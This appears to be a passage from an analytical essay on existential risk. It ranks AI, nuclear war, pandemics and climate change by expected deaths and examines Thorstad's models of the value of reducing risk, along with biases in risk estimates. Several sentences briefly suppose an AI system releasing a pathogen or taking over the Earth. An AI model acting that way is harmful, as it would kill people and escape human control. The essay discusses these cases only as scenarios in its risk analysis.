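| AI | 0.38% | 1 | 65 million | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 2 | 84 million | 1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3 | 17 million | 4 |
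| Climate change | 0.001% (assumed) | 4 | 78 million (assumed) | 2 |

Every threat changes rank. Climate change rises from last to second because it would kill people steadily and with near certainty, while most of the risk from AI comes from disasters that probably won't happen.

The new ranking is sensitive to its assumptions. If lesser catastrophes killed fewer than about 1.1 billion people on average, AI would overtake nuclear war. Climate change would fall to third if it killed half a million people a year instead of a million. With the specialists' medians, AI comes first on both measures, since a 3% chance of extinction alone amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

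The calculation leaves out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. Including attacks by lone terrorists would probably not change the ranking. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or fewer than a million by 2100.

Threats can reasonably be ranked by expected deaths or by the risk of extinction. Expected deaths include only people who die this century, while someone who ranks threats by extinction risk may care most about the generations who would never live.

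### Does climate change belong near the bottom?

Ord's figure for climate change already allows for surprises. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of* (2020) reports that he thinks climate change could be as great an existential risk as nuclear war if it turns out much more severe than many expect. Kemp and colleagues complain that researchers have neglected the worst cases. Their complaint is a reason to be less certain that the direct risk is as low as Ord and MacAskill think, but a lack of research doesn't show that the risk is higher.

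The harm from climate change depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage each degree does. Ord's revision relies on good news about emissions and warming. But a commenter in the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited* points out that between 2014 and 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of serious harm, in some cases by roughly a degree. The commenter is somewhat sceptical of this change, but thinks it could cancel the benefit of lower expected warming. Serious harm is still far less than extinction, so the change matters more for a ranking by deaths than for one by extinction risk.

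The strongest reason to move climate change up the list is that it may be a risk factor, a condition that raises existential risk without directly causing extinction. Suppose other threats pose a 10% existential risk in a century with a war between great powers and 5% in a century without one. If climate change raised the chance of such a war from 20% to 30%, it would add half a percentage point to the total risk, five times Ord's figure for climate change.

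These numbers are invented, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that interactions of this kind are hard to estimate. They also lead to double counting, because a nuclear war that climate change helped cause would count under both threats. A fair ranking would have to include the indirect effects of every threat. Nuclear war, for example, is also a risk factor, because it would leave survivors less able to deal with other threats. Climate change ranks low among direct causes of extinction, but nobody knows where it would rank if indirect effects were included.

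### One in 30 or "extremely low"?

The estimates for engineered pandemics vary even more, from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's "extremely low" to Ord's one in 30, though Ord's figure also covers outcomes other than extinction.

Different definitions cannot fully explain the gap between Ord's estimate and the tournament forecasts of the superforecasters. They gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if every such disaster permanently destroyed humanity's potential, the existential risk would be 0.8%, about a quarter of Ord's 3.3%. The biological specialists gave the same disaster a 3% chance, so their forecast is close to Ord's only if humanity would almost never recover. Ord's estimate covers twenty more years, but that is too little to close the gap with the superforecasters.

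Here too, the specialists and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Their estimates differ about fourfold for catastrophe and a hundredfold for extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the specialists expected a third of these catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80.

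Nobody can check the arguments behind this disagreement, because the organisers asked about these outcomes only in surveys, without written reasons. They feared that a discussion might produce dangerous information. The specialists' high estimate is harder to understand because they expected fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their estimates of particular attacks to their estimates of the overall risk. Alternatively, the specialists may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

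Engineered pandemics could therefore rank second, where Ord puts them, or below nuclear war, where the superforecasters put them. Ord's estimate of one in 30 looks high compared with the forecasts of catastrophe, and Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that Thorstad also considers it too high. But seven specialists and a survey that gives no reasons are not enough evidence to settle on a much lower number.

### From the size of a risk to its priority

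The priority of a risk depends on its size, how neglected it is, and how much extra effort would reduce it, so the largest risk is not always the one to work on first. Suppose one threat carries a 3% risk and already receives so much money that another $100 million would remove only a thousandth of that risk. A second threat carries a 1% risk, but few people work on it, and the same money would remove a hundredth. The $100 million would reduce total risk by 0.003 percentage points if spent on the first threat and by 0.01 if spent on the second.

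The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending money on these threats. Superforecasters answered this after the tournament and put nuclear war first and AI second.

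Hadshar suggests that participants considered AI underfunded compared with nuclear risk. That would explain why they put AI first when adding to existing budgets but not when starting from nothing. The evidence is thin, because before the tournament the superforecasters had put AI first on the $50 billion question too. They may also have favoured AI simply because they thought it more likely to cause extinction.

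How neglected a risk is can change faster than the risk does. Ord noted in his revision that funding for work on nuclear risk had collapsed, which would make each extra dollar there more valuable even if the danger had stayed the same. But neglect doesn't justify spending money where it can't help. Hadshar points out that if nobody could do anything about the risk from AI, its size would make no difference to how people should spend their money.

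## Working out how much it is worth to reduce the risk

Thorstad argues that, for someone who cares about humanity's whole future, a higher existential risk is not necessarily worth more to reduce, because if the risk is high in every century, there is less future to save. People often infer that a higher risk is worth more to reduce, which seems obvious because a likely danger usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one.

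In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. The idea behind it goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones and that people should maximise expected value, then tries to show that the thesis conflicts with a high estimate of risk.

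### The simple model

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised the model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Since humanity survives *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*i*, the expected value of the future is

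*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

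*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting risk by a given proportion does not depend on the level of risk. A 10% cut is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. At 20%, it removes two percentage points of risk and protects a future worth 5*v*. At 0.1%, it removes only 0.01 percentage points but protects a future worth 1,000*v*.

A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, equal to 100 billion years of life for a population of 10 billion. But arguments for astronomical value usually concern tiny reductions in risk. In this model, a cut of one trillionth is worth one year of life, so lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

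The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker if the cut is measured in percentage points. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*. It might still be better to spend money on the higher risk, because a percentage point may be much cheaper to remove when the risk is high. This is the case if removing it costs less than a tenth as much at 20% as at 2%.

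### When later centuries are worth more

Later centuries could be worth more than this one if more people are alive or their lives are better. Thorstad considers futures in which the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the square of that time, or its cube. Cubic growth might occur if people settled space in all directions at a constant speed. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

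| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk on both views, but far more on the optimist's than on the pessimist's. With quadratic growth, the same cut in risk is worth about 11,000 times as much at 0.2% as at 20%.

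If the value of a century grows exponentially by 25% or more per century, or only about 0.22% a year, the sum becomes infinite even at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad replies that such growth could not continue forever. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. People also would not become happier in proportion to their wealth.

A large but limited rise in value is harder to dismiss. A commenter in the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that humanity, which now uses very little of the sun's energy, could expand rapidly until a century was worth at least a billion times as much as this one, and then stop growing. If that happened by the next century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80 million *v*, even if the risk in every later century stayed at 20%. Thorstad agreed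 that growth of this kind deserved its own model. The astronomical value thesis can therefore survive a permanently high risk, but only if the future becomes extremely valuable before an existential catastrophe occurs.

### Cuts that last

The simple model also assumes that people can affect the risk only in their own century. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries would be worth *N* times *v*, so even an institution that kept humanity perfectly safe for 300 years would be worth only 3*v*.

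If people could cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century, the benefit would be *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. A 10% cut would lower a permanent risk of 20% to 18% and raise the value of the future from 4*v* to about 4.6*v*. A 90% cut would lower the risk to 2% and add 45*v*. Thorstad doubts that anyone today could reduce the risk in every future century, because the institutions needed, or their successors, would have to last for millions of years.

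The effect of some measures may not last even a century. In the discussion of Mathers's (2025) question, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Vasco Grilo worries that many efforts would only postpone extinction slightly. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the simple model to allow for effects that last for different lengths of time and for more varied patterns of risk and growth.

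### Adding a time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile a high present risk with the astronomical value thesis is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, *s*. Once humanity reaches safety, its future is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. A cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

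The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *fv*. The part after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

For example, let the risk be 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. A 10% cut now raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%, and the chance of surviving both centuries from 64% to 65.6%. The extra 1.6 percentage points, multiplied by 999*v*, give about 16*v*, compared with 0.1*v* in the simple model. (Thorstad writes 160 centuries for this case, but his table gives that value only for a later risk of 0.01%.)

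| Risk after the perilous period | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.39*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The benefit shrinks quickly as the perilous period gets longer, because humanity becomes unlikely to reach the end of it. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

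If the perilous period is short, a higher present risk does make reducing it more valuable, as is commonly inferred. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 1*v* when the present risk is 1% and 16*v* when it is 20%. With twenty perilous centuries, raising the present risk from 1% to 20% lowers the value from 0.84*v* to 0.39*v*. As the risk rises, a proportional cut adds more to the chance of reaching safety until the risk reaches about 1/*N*, and then adds progressively less. Pessimism about this century therefore strengthens the case for reducing the risk only if it is combined with optimism about later centuries.

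### Will the risk fall?

That combination needs a defence. Most people who think the risk is high blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should stay high or rise. The risk would have to fall 200-fold to get from 20% to 0.1%. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall and finds none of them conclusive.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of any global loss, so joining a united world would make the risk at most twenty times as important to it. This calculation covers only how much governments would care about the risk. Unity might reduce the risk further if it also ended their arms races. On patience, Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government that cared far more about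 distant generations than they did. He is right that Ord gives few details of how these virtues would develop, or how quickly.

Economic growth could make societies willing to pay for safety, as in the models of Aschenbrenner and Trammell. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that real societies would spend as much as the models' planner. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer others to pay for it. Spending may also fail to buy safety. Protecting the Earth from large asteroids would require learning to deflect them, but Ord opposes research on this because someone could use the same methods to steer one towards the Earth.

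Settling space would protect humanity from disasters confined to one planet, but most of these are natural, and Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a hostile AI system could take over the Earth but be defeated by a few colonists on Mars, or that people could spread a deadly virus around the world but not to a nearby planet. Distance might protect settlements around other stars, but reaching enough stars would take many thousands of years.

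A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that a civilisation spread over many stars would be almost indestructible because it would have so many settlements. This is true if disasters strike each settlement independently. If ten settlements each had a 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million. But if a single cause had a 1% chance of destroying them all, adding settlements would never reduce the total risk below 1%.

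Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, which is that advanced AI could end the time of perils. A footnote in *High risk, low reward* explains that this raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is large because the people most worried about AI often expect it to bring lasting safety if it goes well. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benign AI system with a permanent advantage over all rivals might neutralise the other existential risks. It also distinguishes risks that continue as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, for example, that danger may not return.

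These replies add an assumption to the argument. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* notes that the original version relied only on dangerous technology and a large future population. The revised version also assumes a technology that could remove nearly all other risks, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

Even without AI, a fall in risk might not be especially surprising. Another commenter on the 2022 paper points out that humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low. If it is high now, it could either stay high or return to its old level, and the commenter sees no reason to strongly favour a permanent rise. The old level would be low enough for the 0.1% row of the time of perils table, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from the survival of *Homo sapiens* that natural risk is at most about 0.1% per century. Others replied that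 the risk could also keep rising, or go up and down, and the commenter admitted overlooking this. History alone can't settle whether the risk will fall, but it doesn't justify confidence that it never will.

### When nobody knows the later risk

Thorstad's models use one fixed value for each risk, but nobody knows these values. One can account for this uncertainty by calculating how much reducing the risk is worth under each possible set of values, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each set is.

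Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% per century after two centuries. A 10% cut now is worth 0.1*v* in the likelier case and 16*v* in the other, so the average is about 1.7*v*. About 95% of this comes from the less likely case. If there were a 1% chance that the later risk was one in a billion per century, that possibility alone would make the cut worth about 160,000*v*.

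The same effect appears in estimates of survival. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18%. A constant rate of 0.017% a year would give the same chance, and that is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's.

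Bentham's Bulldog relies on this kind of averaging. He supposes that humanity has only a 10% chance of ever being able to reduce its risk to nearly zero, and only a 10% chance of getting that far without another catastrophe after escaping one. This makes preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable than if survival were guaranteed. He then gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, for an expected 10^48, which is still 10^46 after dividing by a hundred. He thinks Thorstad's argument would work only if the probability of a huge future fell as fast as its size increased, and that nobody can be sure it does.

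Mathers asked in May 2025 whether leading longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, had answered Thorstad. Nobody pointed to a major published reply written since Thorstad's papers. Trammell, who knows Thorstad, said that earlier work had already refuted his important arguments, and that most of the few people studying these questions had since moved on to AI. Leah Pierson posted an interview in which Thorstad answered the argument from uncertainty. People tell him, for example, that there is a one in 10^8 chance he is wrong about population and a one in 10^9 chance he is wrong about the time of perils, and that the future is still large enough to make up for such small chances. He calls his approach "shedding zeros". If the case for the far future starts out 10^15 times stronger than the alternatives, it may survive either concession alone, but the two together would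 weaken it by a factor of 10^17.

Thorstad is right that people have to add up their concessions, but his sceptical arguments do not justify odds as long as one in a billion. Showing that nobody has a good argument that risk will fall is very different from showing that it almost certainly won't. A 1% or 10% chance seems more reasonable, though these are guesses too. When a reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* asked why its author gave long-term survival a 5% or 10% chance rather than 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

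Averaging also lets even a tiny chance of an infinitely valuable future outweigh everything else. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* observes that this chance would remain whatever people did, so every option would have infinite value and the calculation could not choose between them. Thorstad suspects that people should not let very small chances of enormous gains decide what they do. This objection is weaker when the chance of a safe future is 10%, but it applies again if a particular donation has only a one in 10^20 chance of preventing extinction, as in one of Bentham's Bulldog's examples.

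### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that published calculations also exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk because they contain three mistakes.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a century with the risk over the whole future. Bostrom assumes the Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, and concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 10^8 lives. Thorstad replies that this calculation holds only if the cut applies to the cumulative risk. To have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. No single generation could secure this, because every later one would also have to keep the risk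 low.

This corrects Bostrom's calculation, but uncertainty about later risk restores part of his estimate. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will be almost perfectly safe after this century, lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 still saves an expected 10^7 lives.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that would remain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support a population of 10 billion for a million years, and they used three methods to estimate the biological risk. Thorstad recalculated the cost of saving a year of life, assuming a total existential risk of 20% per century.

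| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With background risk, cut in every century | With background risk, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

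The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. All the figures in the last column are higher, though many governments would still accept the lowest. If the total risk stays at 20%, the cost per year of life of reducing the risk in this century only is inversely proportional to the biological risk. Ord gives a much higher biological risk, one in 30, and a total risk of one in six. If the total risk stayed at one in six in every century, the cost would be about $125 per year of life, close to that of the health charities. It would be far lower if the time of perils were short.

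Trammell defended the case for the far future with a different example, asteroid tracking. He cited an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that money spent on it does more than twice as much good in the long term as the best health charity does in the short term. Thorstad accepts that there was once a strong case for asteroid tracking, but he considers it special because astronomers can predict asteroids' paths. A commenter added that background risk weakens even this example, since someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within decades should expect asteroid tracking to protect a much shorter future.

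Thorstad's last objection is that these calculations are based on how many people a place could support, not how many are likely to live there. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people living on Earth for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10^16 lives. But women now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and birth rates in most developed countries have been too low for decades to maintain the population. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the rate settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no existential risk. In that case, preventing extinction would protect only a few times as many people as are alive now, and encouraging births could matter more.

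Birth rates over the next two thousand years are even harder to predict than risk over the next century. Ryan Greenblatt replied to Mathers that families who have more children should eventually make up more of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents. Greenblatt also pointed out that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad agrees that digital populations might grow in a way that human ones would not, and says anyone who values them should take more interest in their safety.

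Estimates that include space settlement still need realistic assumptions about population. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people start spreading through space in a thousand years' time, at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk does more good than spending it on a health programme if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changed one assumption, letting settlers spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

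### For people alive now

Someone who values only people alive now can ignore most of this dispute. A catastrophe would kill those people however long humanity might otherwise have lasted, so the value of reducing the risk doesn't depend on the length of the future. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of near-term extinction by a tenth saves an expected 160 million lives if the chance falls from 20% to 18%, and 16 million if it falls from 2% to 1.8%. On this view, the common inference that a higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable is correct.

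If engineered pandemics have a one in 30 chance of killing everyone alive today, cutting that risk by 1% saves about 2.7 million expected lives. If the cut costs $250 billion, that is about $94,000 per life. American policy values a single year of life at more than that, about $250,000, but bed nets can prevent a death from malaria for about $5,000. The cut would be as cost-effective as bed nets if it cost $13 billion. If the biological risk were 0.008%, spending $250 billion to cut it by 1% would save only about 6,400 expected lives, at nearly $40 million each.

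The value of reducing the risk for people alive today therefore depends heavily on its probability. Because Ord's estimate of one in 30 covers more than extinction, the true cost per life may be higher. But preparations against pandemics would also prevent smaller outbreaks, a benefit this calculation leaves out. Thorstad accepts that some ways of reducing existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and says his arguments do little to challenge them.

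## Testing a judgement for pessimistic and optimistic distortion

The value of reducing a risk depends on how probable the risk is, and for most technologies that probability is somebody's judgement. Influences other than evidence, such as a frightening film, a wish to sound serious, or a salary, can distort that judgement. One way to spot such an influence is to ask whether it would affect the judgement just as much if the danger were not real. A film about a plague makes plagues seem more likely whether or not they are. A measurement of how fast a virus spreads doesn't have this fault, because a harmless virus would give a different result.

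Critics of high estimates have named several distorting influences, but most of these can also push an estimate down.

### Biased imagination

Nobody has seen humanity go extinct, so people have to imagine it to judge how likely it is. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the psychology of such judgements to large disasters.

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause of death. A threat that often appears in films and headlines will therefore tend to seem more probable than it is. The same habit makes people underrate disasters they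 have never experienced. On flood plains, people treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one, and many refuse even heavily subsidised insurance. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason.

Another error is the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the likelihood of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

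Detail can make both predictions of doom and reassurances seem more credible. Yudkowsky's example of a detailed reassurance is the claim that nobody need worry about a nanotechnology war, because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, prevent its spread until a perfect defence exists, and keep control indefinitely. If a reassurance depends on five independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 59%.

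People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. Many different threats could cause extinction, so this error would make people's estimates of the total risk too low.

A related effect, which psychologists call unpacking, works in the opposite direction. People often give a higher total when a question names the parts than when it asks about the whole. In a 1993 study, American business students who were about to visit Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, which included that flight. Naming each way humanity could end might inflate estimates in the same way.

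The 2022 forecasting tournament shows no sign of this. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and natural pandemics add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% estimate for all causes. The experts' medians add up to 4.6%, compared with 6% for all causes. This is only a rough check, because the all-cause estimates also cover other threats and medians don't have to add up exactly.

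People's general feelings about a technology can also affect their estimates. Finucane and colleagues found that people who were told about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power also judged it to be less risky, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky noticed this in himself. He once expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology and felt no anxiety about it. After studying it more closely, he expected the same benefits but worried about AI more than any other technology. Anyone who thinks the technologies they like are also the safe ones should check whether they have judged benefits and risks separately.

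Yudkowsky also describes an experiment on overconfidence in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. He infers that if an expert says "a million to one" without data or a precise model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1.

That is a good reason to distrust very small numbers, but not a good reason to replace them with 5%. The people in the experiment were choosing between two answers, so a careless guess would be wrong about half the time. But most disasters that someone could describe never happen, so a careless prediction that one won't happen is usually right.

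Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that there was no experimental research specifically on the psychology of existential risk. Some of the biases he lists lead to pessimism and others to optimism, and nobody knows which effect is larger. He also warns that people who learn about biases tend to find them in their opponents. People ask whether the evidence forces them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. He advises identifying an opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology.

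### Following a figure to its source

Thorstad looks for factual errors of this kind. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he argues that many published estimates of existential risk are too high. He starts with Ord's estimate that climate change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

Ord's figure is largely an allowance for surprisingly severe warming. Some allowance is reasonable, but its size comes from Ord's judgement. No historical record or model shows that it should be one in 1,000 rather than one in 100 or one in 100,000.

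The figure therefore has weak support, but it could as easily be too low as too high. Checking only high estimates will miss errors in low ones. For example, the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pandemics comes from a survey that didn't collect written reasons.

Climate change also hardly affects the total. Without its risk, Ord's figure would fall from 16.7% to 16.6%. AI and engineered pandemics account for about four fifths of his one in six, so the evidence for those estimates matters much more. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write that Ord's AI estimate relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, and they doubt that such a survey can show whether AI is an existential risk. Ord also gives arguments for his estimate, but they don't determine a number.

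### The charge of cultural pessimism

Pinker attributes high estimates of existential risk to the culture of the people who make them. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that some supposed existential threats are products of cultural pessimism, and that people should treat the real ones as problems to solve. He thinks intellectuals often mistake gloom for moral seriousness.

Pinker also argues that false alarms do harm. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped drive the nuclear arms race, and the fear that Iraq might be developing nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. He adds that talk of doom may make people fatalistic, because someone who thinks humanity is finished has little reason to make sacrifices for its future.

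In the same year, the philosopher Émile Torres published a detailed critique of one section of Pinker's chapter. Torres accused Pinker of quoting writers out of context, misrepresenting the people he criticised, and using poor sources.

Bostrom and Ord, two of the best-known scholars in the field, both have high hopes for technology and the distant future, so the label "pessimist" does not fit them very well. Their picture, in which humanity will either perish or flourish for millions of years, looks more like millennialism, the belief that a complete transformation of the world is near. People in the field knew of this resemblance by 2008, when James Hughes gave a talk at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford on avoiding millennialist biases and classified such beliefs from many cultures.

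But a resemblance to old prophecies is not evidence about the size of a risk. Yudkowsky imagines a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic might call it apocalyptic and say that its author cannot cope with modern technology. That could be fair criticism of the novel, but we can learn how often asteroids hit the Earth only from astronomy and the historical record. Torres's critique of Pinker is limited in the same way. If Pinker misquoted people, his account of the field is less reliable, but that would not make engineered pandemics more likely.

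Counting false alarms is also harder than it seems, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may later look groundless. Governments acted on warnings about ozone depletion, for example, and someone who knew only that the worst had not happened might call the warnings a needless scare.

People are more likely to think a disaster should have been guarded against once they know it happened. In an experiment based on a real legal case, people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. At least 24% of those who knew only what the city had known thought it should have, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had happened. Telling people to ignore the outcome made no difference. Readers of a history of past warnings will therefore tend to see the unfulfilled ones as sillier than they were and the fulfilled ones as more obvious.

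### Whose values count?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the distortion begins with the definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp posted the first version of their paper in December 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to explore forms of life beyond the human;
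- total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being;
- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same class. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

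A broader definition of existential risk can raise an estimate without any new evidence about the threats. Suppose someone gives extinction a 3% chance, permanent tyranny 3%, and permanent technological stagnation 4%, and treats these as mutually exclusive. On Bostrom's definition, the existential risk is 10%. It is 6% for someone who would be content with stagnation, and 3% for someone who counts only extinction.

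Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He wants people to make the world safe first, then reflect for a long time on what future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which dangers threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They recommend studying the likelihood of extinction and other catastrophes separately from how bad they would be. The 2022 tournament did this by asking only how many people would die or survive, which makes its forecasts easier to interpret.

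Cremer and Kemp's other main criticism is that the field assumes technological determinism, the idea that people can do little to stop a technology from arriving. Bostrom conjectured that unless technological development stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important capability. Someone who believes this will expect more danger than someone who thinks governments can ban the worst inventions, and may also overlook bans as a remedy.

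As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp describe how the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 international convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed research on them. Cremer and Kemp also ask why Bostrom's policy of speeding up some technologies and slowing down others should be easier than a ban. That policy requires people to know years in advance which inventions will be dangerous, and then to regulate many connected fields around the world.

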